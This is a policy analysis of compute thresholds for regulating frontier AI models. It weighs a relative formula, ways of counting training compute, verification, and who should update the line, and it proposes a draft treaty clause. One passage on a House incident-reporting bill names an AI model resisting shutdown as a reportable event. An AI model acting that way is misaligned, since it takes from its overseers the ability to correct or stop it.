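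In California, each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 FLOP. This works for a fixed threshold, but a state that switched to M / k would have to start collecting figures on training compute.

### What counts as part of a run

Reports are comparable only if all developers count operations the same way. The choice of method matters less for a relative threshold than for a fixed one. Epoch AI, for instance, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If every developer counted the pair as one, all the figures, including M, would halve, and the same models would still be within a factor of ten of the largest. Under a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same change would exempt every model originally counted at between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

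Reported run sizes are hard to compare when developers count operations differently. Two companies with identical runs will report figures that differ by a factor of 1.7 if one assumes its chips achieved 30% of their top speed and the other assumes 50%. The rules should require developers to report a measured count of operations wherever they have one.

Which compute a company counts makes a bigger difference. IBM told the Index that it had spent about $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and $2 million on post-training and related experiments. If costs are a fair guide to compute, a company in IBM's position could truthfully report either its pre-training compute or a total three times as large. If the company with the largest run reported the total while everyone else reported pre-training alone, the rule would cover about 8 new models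 a year instead of 14. The gap between the two figures may be even larger at the frontier, where, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer, the big companies are putting a lot of compute into experiments to find the best training methods.

A workable principle is to count every operation that helped to produce the finished model's parameters, and nothing else. Applied to the disputed items, it gives these results:

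| Item | Count it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the base model | Yes, even if another company did it | The finished model inherits its abilities |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, including the answers the model generates during training | They account for a growing share of capability |
| Synthetic data | Yes, if the developer trained on it | Otherwise a developer could move compute out of the run and into the data |
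| Failed runs | Only the part before a saved version that training resumed from | The rest left no trace in the model |
| Small experiments | No | They improve the method, but their parameters go in the bin |
| Several variants of one base model | Count each variant separately and never add them up | Ten variants of a 10^26 base are not a 10^27 run |

California's law already counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately, so a regulator can't take M from the database's main compute column and compare it with figures reported under this rule.

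Some cases will still need a decision, such as when a developer generates a hundred answers to each question and trains only on the best one. The computation used to generate the other ninety-nine should probably count, because they helped to identify the best answer. Counting it would let a company inflate its total by generating more answers than it needs, although the company would have to pay for the chips to do so.

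### Keeping the figures secret

Companies will object less to reporting if their rivals never see the numbers. The procedure could work like this:

1. Each developer reports every run above the fixed line to its national regulator, with the chips it used, the dates, and the calculation.
2. The regulator checks the largest figures against a second source.
3. It sends only its highest verified figure to the central body, or its three highest from different developers if the reference is the third-largest run.
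4. The central body works out M and publishes the threshold for the next quarter.

Publishing the threshold reveals M exactly, because everyone knows k and can multiply the threshold by it. If the reference is the largest run, the first announcement discloses the run's size, which its developer had kept secret.

Rounding the published threshold solves most of the problem. Suppose M is 8 × 10^26 FLOP and k is 10, so the exact threshold is 8 × 10^25. The central body could round this down to the nearest step on a scale of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and publish 5 × 10^25. Rivals would learn only that M is between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27, which is about as much as they can already learn from public estimates. Rounding down makes the rule a little stricter, in this case covering about 17 models a year instead of 14. Basing the threshold on the third-largest run gives further protection, because outsiders can't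 be sure whose run it is.

### Whether anyone can check the reports

The simplest check is to compare a reported run with the developer's total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use, including what they rent from others. The estimates are rough. In May 2026 an analyst at Epoch AI said they had no great figure for each of the five, although OpenAI had disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which gives some idea of how many chips it has. This check can catch a developer that claims a run larger than its chips could have performed, but not one that reports too little, because the rest of the computing power could have gone into serving users.

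Company records would give a much tighter check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its chip-hours in a database, including who ran each job and why. They want to verify how companies divide their compute between research and other uses, but the same log would show how much went into a particular run. They don't think the basic version could withstand determined cheating, but they argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. An error of that size in M would change the number of covered models by less than one, so the method would be more than accurate enough for a relative threshold if it performs as they expect.

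An inspector can also test whether a reported run took place. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and the inspector repeats a randomly chosen stretch between two copies to see whether it gives the same result. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this kind of rerun of declared work, and four include cryptographic proof of training. Both methods guard well against exaggeration, since a company that invents a run has no saved copies to show. They work less well against a developer that declares one stretch of training and hides another.

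Hardware that records everything a cluster does could close part of that gap, but it isn't ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network traffic and keeps evidence that both sides of an agreement can trust. The design is still schematic and doesn't address compute that a developer never declares.

For now, a regulator would depend on signed reports, records from cloud providers, and penalties for lying. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this is enough, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie brazenly to the government when it stands a good chance of getting caught. That is convincing for a company that wants to hide a whole frontier run, since hundreds of employees and at least one electricity supplier would know about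 it. It is less convincing for a company that reports the run but understates its size by two-thirds, since only a few people may know the true total. Fortunately, understating the largest run lowers the threshold. Inspectors with limited time should start with whichever company claims the largest run, because that run sets the threshold.

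## Choosing between a formula, an official and a legislature

Once a regulator has a figure for M that it trusts, it can calculate the new threshold in a few seconds. None of the frontier AI laws now in force in the EU or the American states calculates its threshold from M. Their thresholds stay fixed until someone changes them. Some bills give that job to an official, others leave it to the legislature, and the EU uses a mixture of the two.

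A good way of setting the threshold should update it quickly enough to matter, let developers work out their duties in advance, and leave someone accountable for the result. It should also keep the threshold from drifting in a direction nobody chose when the government doesn't act, because governments most often leave technical numbers unchanged.

### The EU's relative definition and fixed number

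Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act sets a moving standard by defining high-impact capabilities in comparison with the most advanced models. No one can apply that definition by calculation alone, so Article 51 adds a presumption that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

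The European Commission can also cover models below the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the legal research group LawAI, explains that the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission weighs seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. It could therefore cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, which the threshold missed.

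Heim and Koessler read the definition as covering a group that changes over time, so they conclude that the threshold has to change as the frontier moves. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block. The Act lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for a change. In August 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

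The Act's presumption becomes less believable every year. A company that trains a model today with GPT-4's compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, uses about a fiftieth of what GPT-6 Astra took, yet the Act presumes that its model is among the most advanced in the world. The company may well want to rebut this, but it needs test results as well as the compute figure, because R1 showed how capable a model from a small training run can be. It also has to guess how far behind the leading models its own must be to count as inferior, because the definition specifies no distance. If thirty developers make the same argument, the Commission will be applying a relative threshold one model at a time.

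Even so, the EU's line can move up or down, and the Commission can correct individual mistakes without moving it. The weakness is that both require the Commission to act. Because it has not acted, k has grown from about 5 to nearly 100, which helps address concerns about models well behind the frontier but creates more paperwork to review.

### An official who can only raise the line

The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold of 10^26 FLOP by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and publish a decision on "whether an increase is warranted". A new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published.

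The update clause does not let the official lower the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the standard it sets. The official is supposed to choose the level that best covers the models presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better hardware is a fair reason to raise the threshold, since it brings a 10^26 run within reach of ordinary firms. Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower it. If methods improve threefold a year, an official applying the standard would want to cut the threshold by a factor of 27 over three years, but could treat the improvement only as a reason not to raise it.

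A later official might not be able to undo a mistake. If one Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 and the next finds that models at 3 × 10^26 are dangerous, going back to 10^26 would not be an "increase". A court might allow the second official to repeal the first one's rule, but developers would have a strong reason to sue.

The 180 days' notice is also odd. A company about to acquire duties needs notice so it can hire people and run tests. Here the threshold can only rise, so a change can only remove duties, and companies don't need six months to prepare for that. The delay does give Congress time to object, which may be reason enough to keep it.

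Speed is a bigger problem. *Legal Considerations* says the usual American process for making a rule, in which an agency publishes a proposal and answers public comments, takes several months to several years. White House review of major rules typically adds several months. If the official waits for the two-year review, spends a year on the rule and then gives 180 days' notice, the line moves after three and a half years. In that time, the largest run would grow about 280-fold at the long-term rate of five times a year, or about fivefold at the slower pace since Grok-3. An official in a hurry could probably finish in about a year.

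There is less need for an increase than the clause suggests, because the bill has another way of sparing small companies. Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report about a new model, but a full safety framework and an annual audit are only compulsory for a "large" one. That means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. A startup that trains one 10^26 model on a modest budget has the lighter duties already. (So does a laboratory that spends $5 billion before it sells anything, since a large developer has to meet both tests, and that seems a much worse gap.)

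Reviewing the definition also requires expert staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft of the legislation authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts. The newer bill does little more than define the Under Secretary's post. An office without specialists will struggle to judge how fast algorithms are improving, and the easiest course will be to accept what the companies tell it.

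A mistaken increase would have done more harm under the July text than it would now. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a ban on new state obligations for frontier safety, aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A model that the Under Secretary exempted might therefore have been free of state duties too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

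### An official with no number at all

At the other extreme, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another House bill, contains no compute figure. It gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the covered models. The Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model could do the things companies would report under the bill, such as resisting shutdown or materially helping someone make a biological weapon.

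The bill is about as flexible as a law can be. A Secretary could adopt M / k, a fixed number, a set of tests or all three. But a developer can't tell from the bill whether it has duties, and a Secretary who dislikes regulation could set the thresholds so high that they cover almost nothing. The bill also has no schedule for revising the thresholds.

President Biden's 2023 executive order was a compromise between these two bills. It required the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 FLOP until the department acted. It set a separate interim threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This would have covered some of the specialised models that a general threshold misses.

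Explicit wording of this kind has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a law that covers any model as capable as a 10^26 model from 2024 without authorising anyone to state the equivalent compute for later years. A company could challenge the agency's updated number in court, and the agency would have a weaker defence than it had before *Loper Bright*. A formula should hold up comparatively well in court, provided the statute contains it and tells the agency to apply it. Companies could still sue over the figure for M, but they would be disputing a fact rather than the meaning of the statute.

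A narrow power to change a threshold's number doesn't help when the measure becomes obsolete, as *Legal Considerations* shows with the US export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s these controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Similarly, if FLOP stops being the right thing to count, neither an official who may only change the number of FLOP nor the formula M / k can fix the definition.

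*Legal Considerations* also describes a different job for the official, keeping a list of what is already understood. American chemicals law works roughly this way. A substance is "new", and faces special controls, if it isn't on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would leave the frontier category once regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks. Such familiarity is a better reason to exempt a model than a rival's larger training run, though somebody would have to decide how similar two models must be for knowledge of one to count for the other.

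### Sending the question back to the legislature

Some bills let officials do the analysis but leave the decision to elected members. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would ban the release of any model above 10^26 FLOP unless the developer took part in government testing, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

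A joint resolution, like an ordinary bill, goes through both chambers and then to the president. The clause therefore lets the Secretary do little more than make a suggestion, which Congress could have asked for anyway. The testing programme would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it. Even at the slow pace of the past two years, the largest training run would grow about 27-fold in that time.

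The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an earlier Senate bill with the same compute figure, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. California's SB 53 calls for a reassessment every year, the most frequent review of the three, but the reviewers can only give advice, and the legislature still has to pass an amendment. LawAI's comments on an earlier California policy report recommended regular reviews too, along with a capable body that has the information and expertise to make the updates well.

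Legislatures can act quickly when they want to. In March 2026, New York amended its frontier AI law to match California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The amendment removed an exemption for models whose training compute cost less than $100 million, so the law now applies to more cheap models with large training runs. It also removed a clause that covered distilled models, though distillation is one of the easiest ways to produce a dangerous capability while staying below the compute threshold. A formula would have updated only the 10^26 figure, which has little to do with either change.

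The main advantage of having the legislature set the line is that voters know whom to blame. This approach is most dangerous when the law also stops anyone else from acting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes this complaint about a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft would override state frontier laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. A coverage line that only Congress could change would have the same problem.

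A law's starting date can also cause delay. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, the strongest of three current proposals in Congress, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At fivefold growth a year, a threshold that was up to date when the bill passed would be out by a factor of 11 before anyone applied it. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calls the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes" in a press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would let the regulator hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This moving limit would restrict what covered companies may do, but it doesn't settle which companies are covered.

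Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the third of the proposals, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Under a licensing law like that, developers need to be able to predict well in advance whether a model will be covered, because they can't sell a covered model without approval.

### Formulas that lawmakers have already tried

American lawmakers have written self-adjusting thresholds before, without using the M / k formula. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had two such thresholds at different stages.

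The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. The threshold in the second test falls as methods improve, which is the direction that public safety requires. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year from the middle of 2024, the threshold at the end of 2026 would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If it falls tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, lower by a factor of 20. A developer would have to work out for itself which number was right.

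After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly replaced the performance test with a cost floor. A model was now covered only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computing cost more than $100 million at cloud market prices. An agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amount.

A dollar floor is an automatic formula, although few people describe it as one, because the amount of compute that $100 million buys rises as chips get cheaper. MIRI puts the price of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars. At that price, $100 million buys about 10^26 FLOP today, so the floor would be starting to matter about now. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the floor would reach 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP in three years.

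A dollar floor compares quite well with M / k. If methods improve threefold a year, a floor that starts at a tenth of the record and rises 49% a year in FLOP terms would cover new models as capable as today's best for about 18 months, even as such models take less compute to train. M / k would cover them for about 10 months if the record grows fivefold a year, and a fixed line would cover them for 25. The floor's inputs are also public, because anyone can look up the price of renting chips, whereas M is usually a company's secret. No single developer can raise the floor by training an enormous model. However, the floor isn't tied to the frontier. If the record grows fivefold a year, the floor will still cover more models every year, though the number will grow more slowly than under a fixed FLOP threshold.

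The closest thing to a relative rule in US law was in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export regulation that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration withdrew that May. It restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It appears to have exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

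In the formula, the reference is then the strongest open model and k is 1. This answers one of the main objections to M / k, that the threshold rises when a company trains a huge model and keeps it closed. Here it rises only when comparable abilities are already public. This is sensible for export controls, since guarding a model achieves little if anybody can download a better one. It would be much too generous as a test for safety duties, because a single company anywhere in the world could lift the duties from everyone else's closed models by publishing a dangerous model.

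### The 2026 argument over 10^25

The current dispute in Washington is mostly about how high to set the threshold, but it depends on the same choice between an absolute and a relative threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make more sense.

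David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more, so the rule would cover developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that it would help the companies already in the lead, because large companies could absorb the cost but small ones couldn't.

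Sacks compares 10^25 with the frontier, and by that comparison it does look low. It corresponds to a k of 100, which by the earlier formula means about 29 new models a year instead of the 14 for a k of 10. Anthropic's framework instead bases the criteria on "our current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", which doesn't depend on how much compute a rival used. If somebody trains a 10^28 model next year, 10^25 will be ten times further below the frontier and Sacks's objection will sound stronger, even though 10^25 models will not have changed.

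The objection about small companies is weak against Anthropic's proposal. An independent developer doesn't earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion a year on research, so the proposal wouldn't cover it. The objection would be fair against a law that copied the threshold but left out the revenue and spending tests, and the EU's threshold has no such tests.

If anything, the money tests exempt too much. A company with little revenue could spend just under $1 billion a year, put a tenth of it into one run, and have no duties under the framework. At today's prices, that tenth would buy nearly 10^26 FLOP. If the spending limit stays the same while chips improve by 49% a year, the largest run such a company can afford doubles about every 21 months, so a spending test needs updating as much as a compute threshold does.

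Suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes rules for its industry, but the lower threshold would burden Anthropic itself. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a 10^26 threshold would exclude them, while a 10^25 threshold would presumably cover many of them. Some of those models advanced the frontier of capability, so 10^25 also looks like the better threshold for a law meant to catch new dangers.

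The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes replacing fixed numbers with a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to develop the definition, with a regular process for updating it. The think tank argues that training compute is a poor measure of reasoning models, which do much of their computation when they answer a question, and that legal definitions may otherwise diverge. New York's switch to California's wording suggests that state definitions, at least, are converging.

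The proposal aims to cover models according to the harm they could do and to keep the category small, and these aims will eventually conflict. If a hundred models can help a novice make a pathogen, a definition based on risk has to cover all of them, but keeping the category small would mean excluding most of them. An agency told to pursue both aims would have to choose between them, and Congress ought to make that choice itself.

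### Picking a default

The table compares the routes for a single country.

| Route | How fast the line can move | What developers can predict | Who answers for it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M / k | Every quarter | The method, but not their rivals' runs | Legislators for k, nobody for M | It rises with the record |
| Dollar floor | As prices fall | Nearly everything | Legislators | It rises as chips get cheaper |
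| Official, either direction | Months to years | The number, until the next rule | The official | It stays put |
| Official, increases only | Months to years | That duties can shrink but not grow | The official | It stays put |
| Legislature | Months to years | The number, until the next law | Elected members | It stays put |

The formula M / k updates the threshold much faster than an official or a legislature would, and it needs no political will once the law is in place, but it is weak on accountability. Legislators choose k, but after that the threshold rises whenever someone buys enough chips for a record training run, and nobody has to explain to the public why a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP no longer needs testing. An official would at least have to publish reasons that a court could examine.

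For a national law, the best choice seems to be an official who can raise or lower the threshold, as long as the office has specialists and a deadline. Notice-and-comment rulemaking can be faster than its reputation suggests. Congress can set a date for the final rule or shorten the comment stage, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department skipped the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip sales to China. The power to lower the threshold matters most. Developers may reasonably want protection against sudden new duties, so the law should require 180 days' notice before those duties take effect.

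A formula is still useful as a fallback. If the official misses the deadline, M / k could set the threshold for reporting and testing until the official decides. This would keep the caseload manageable and put some pressure on people who prefer the old threshold to justify it. For safeguards against theft or misuse, the existing threshold should stay in place, because a missed deadline doesn't justify ending protections for a dangerous model. A treaty has no official whom all the parties trust to choose the threshold, so it must rely more on the formula, and limits on how far the formula can move the threshold matter much more.

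## Drafting the clause and its safeguards

The parties to a treaty can negotiate the threshold and still keep it from going out of date if M / k takes over when they miss a deadline. Drafters usually choose the opposite default. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required an agency to set new compute figures by January 2027. If the agency was late, the old definition would have stayed in force until it acted, according to the text quoted in *Legal Considerations*. A default like that lets anyone who prefers the old number keep it by delaying the update.

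The clause below is for a treaty whose parties have already agreed on 10^26 FLOP and set up a technical secretariat with inspectors. The testing threshold determines which new models need safety tests and a risk report.

> 1. The parties shall agree on a testing threshold every two years. If they miss the deadline, paragraphs 2 to 7 apply until they agree.
> 2. The reference run is the largest training run that the secretariat has verified among models released in the past 24 months.
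> 3. On the first day of each quarter, the secretariat shall divide the size of the reference run by 10. The result is the new threshold, subject to paragraph 4.
> 4. The threshold may not exceed the previous one by more than 19%. It may not be above 5 × 10^26 FLOP or below 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
> 5. The secretariat shall publish the threshold within 30 days and show the parties' inspectors, in confidence, the figures used to calculate it. A party may challenge the figures within 30 days of publication, and a panel of experts shall rule within a further 60 days. If the panel corrects a figure, the secretariat shall recalculate every threshold that depended on it.
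> 6. A higher threshold takes effect 30 days after publication or, if a party challenges it, when the panel upholds it. A lower one takes effect after 180 days, unless a later calculation gives a higher one first.
> 7. The threshold in force on the day a run starts applies to that run for up to nine months. Further training of a finished model is a new run, and its size includes all earlier training.
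> 8. Developers shall notify the secretariat of every run above 10^25 FLOP. The last threshold the parties agreed on shall decide which models need safeguards against theft and misuse.
> 9. The parties may replace the threshold at any time with any number, including one outside the limits in paragraph 4.

### Reasons for the wording

Paragraph 2 measures from the largest run so that the secretariat has to verify only one figure. Using the third-largest run would make the threshold steadier, but it would require three figures from three companies, and the limits in paragraph 4 already partly steady the threshold. The word "verified" prevents a company from raising the threshold just by announcing a larger run. The 24-month window ensures that an unusually large run doesn't set the threshold indefinitely.

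The rules on publication and notice borrow from banking, where regulators have used a relative measure for years. Banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system must hold extra capital. Regulators score each bank on its average share of worldwide totals for measures such as assets, derivatives and cross-border lending. In the United States, the requirement applies to banks with a share of at least 1.3%. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, publishes the totals, each bank's figures and the cut-off score after national authorities validate the data, so any bank can check the calculation. AI companies won't accept that much openness about their training runs, so paragraph 5 lets inspectors check the figures on the companies' behalf.

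Details of the American system come from the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a March proposal to revise it. A bank whose surcharge rises gets an extra year to comply, but a reduction applies without that delay. If the bank's next score is lower, the pending increase shrinks or disappears. Paragraph 6 works the same way on a shorter timescale. When a falling threshold brings new duties, developers get 180 days to prepare, and they avoid those duties if the threshold rises again in the meantime. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would give a company that newly counts as a large developer 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

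Paragraph 7 protects a developer from a change in the threshold halfway through a run. SB 1047 similarly based the cost of training on cloud prices on the day training began. The nine-month limit matches the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. Without the limit, a developer that expected the threshold to fall could start a nominal run to lock in the old one, then do the real training a year later.

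### The safeguards as formulas

A threshold cap, A, is the highest value the line can take:

T = min(A, M / k)

The clause sets A at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Every model trained with more compute than A stays covered, however large the record training run becomes.

A threshold floor, B, is the lowest value:

T = max(B, M / k)

This protects small developers when the figure for M is too low, for instance because the leading companies have stopped reporting. With B at 5 × 10^25, the formula can move the threshold only within one order of magnitude.

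A speed limit restricts each rise to a factor r, where T′ is the previous threshold:

T = min(r × T′, M / k)

The clause uses r = 1.19 per quarter, which lets the line at most double in a year. This limit applies only to rises, so an error that halved the line could take a year to undo. To avoid that delay, paragraph 5 requires a recalculation after a mistake.

The full formula is

T = max(B, min(A, r × T′, M / k))

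The order matters because the floor overrides the speed limit. If the parties' last agreed number had been 10^25, the first calculation would raise the threshold fivefold to reach the floor. A treaty that starts with a low number therefore needs a low floor too.

Paragraphs 3 and 8 tie notification to a fixed threshold and heavier duties to the relative one. Two thresholds are common in treaty proposals. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give compute figures, and three of those set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring and a higher one for a ban. The higher threshold is always 100 times the lower, with 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in one proposal and 10^25 and 10^27 in the other two. All of these numbers are fixed. Letting the upper threshold move is less risky when the lower one is fixed, because the secretariat is still notified of every large run that escapes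 testing.

### Four years under the clause

Suppose the parties miss their deadline when M is 10^27 FLOP, so the formula starts at 10^26, the number they last agreed on. The next table shows what it produces in four situations:

- **Growth.** The largest run grows 4.5 times a year, slightly below Epoch AI's long-term estimate of 5.
- **Plateau.** Companies keep training models of 10^27 FLOP, but nobody goes higher.
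- **Outsized run.** One company releases a 10^28 model in the second month, and everyone else stays at 10^27.
- **Missing figures.** The frontier stays at 10^27, but the leading companies' governments shut out the inspectors. Once the original reference run is more than 24 months old, the largest verified run is only 2 × 10^26.

All thresholds are in units of 10^26 FLOP. The notification line stays at 0.1 throughout.

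| Situation | Safeguards | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | None, or floor only | 1 | 4.5 | 20 | 91 | 410 |
| Growth | Cap | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Growth | Speed limit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Growth | All three | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Plateau | Any or none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outsized run | None, or floor only | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Outsized run | Cap | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
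| Outsized run | Speed limit, or all three | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing figures | None, cap or speed limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Missing figures | Floor, or all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the largest run keeps growing and the rule has only a cap, M / k reaches the cap after ln 5 / ln 4.5 = 1.07 years, or about 13 months. From then on the rule is a fixed threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the caseload grows as it would under any fixed threshold. By the earlier formula, with the largest run taking 16% of the year's training compute, the number of newly covered models rises from 14 a year at the start to 23 in the second year and 42 in the fourth. Kumar and Manning's forecasts are consistent with this. For 2028, the second year here, their medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP and 17 above 10^27, and the cap lies between those two thresholds. Their 90% interval for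 an uncapped rule with k = 10 is 6 to 35 models a year, so the 42 models in the fourth year would be more than an office sized for the relative rule had reason to expect.

That extra work adds less safety than it seems to. If methods improve threefold a year, a new model as capable as Astra falls below the uncapped line after about 11 months. The line hasn't reached the cap by then, so the cap makes no difference. The speed limit extends the time to about 15 months, and a cap of 2 × 10^26 would extend it to about 18.

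The cap matters more in later years. In the fourth year, the uncapped line would exempt a run forty times the size of Astra's, while the capped line would exempt nothing above half of Astra's size. But methods would by then be 81 times more efficient, so a run just below the cap could match a run of 4 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, also forty times the size of Astra's. Parties that care about a particular dangerous capability therefore have to set A well below the compute that capability needs now, and keep lowering A as methods improve.

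Drafters who cap the threshold should expect pressure to loosen the cap. American bank regulation has had a close equivalent since 2015. Alongside each bank's relative score, the Federal Reserve calculates a second score with fixed coefficients, based mostly on worldwide totals from 2012 and 2013, and the bank must meet whichever surcharge is larger. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the fixed scores of the eight biggest American banks rose by 18% in total, while their relative scores fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve concluded that part of the rise reflected economic growth rather than greater danger from the banks. It now proposes to divide the fixed coefficients for most indicators by 1.2 and adjust them for economic growth every year.

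In banking, the two measures took five years to diverge by a fifth. The AI frontier grows 4.5-fold a year, or by a fifth in about six weeks, so companies will call the cap outdated almost at once. The treaty should record why the parties chose A and which capabilities they had in mind, so that anyone who wants to raise the cap has to argue about danger. It would also help to let a two-thirds majority lower the cap but require every party's consent to raise it.

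Small automatic steps also add up. Under the speed limit alone, the line is sixteen times higher after four years. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, an analysis on the trade site Risk.net, similarly criticizes the Federal Reserve's annual adjustment, which it expects to loosen the rule much more in future than at the start.

During a plateau, none of the safeguards has any effect. The danger then comes from better methods, which the formula ignores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques reduced the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly ten. If k is 10, one advance of that size could let a model just below the threshold match what the largest run achieved without it.

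The compute used to train the best models can also level off while the largest training runs keep growing. According to the same analysis, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but the models they produced weren't always better. With Grok 4 as the reference run, a k = 10 line would have been at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so some of the best models could have been exempt. Parties should therefore treat a long plateau in the best models' training compute as a reason to meet early, even if the caseload looks manageable.

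### Timing runs around the calculation date

Banks show how companies can respond to a rule that measures them on a single day. American surcharges depend largely on figures from 31 December, and some banks shrink their derivatives and other positions before that date. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports research by the committee that attributes about half of the year-end shrinkage at these banks to deliberate adjustment. The Federal Reserve has proposed using averages of daily or monthly figures over the year instead.

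AI developers can time their training runs and releases to help their models avoid coverage. A company planning a mid-sized run can wait until the line has risen above it. The company with the largest run can release a new record-size model just before the calculation date, which helps exempt its own smaller models a quarter earlier. If the line were calculated once a year, with no limit on how fast it could rise, it could rise 4.5-fold while a company waited a few weeks. Under the clause, waiting for the next calculation helps only if the run is no more than 19% above the line, and few companies would delay a frontier model by months for that.

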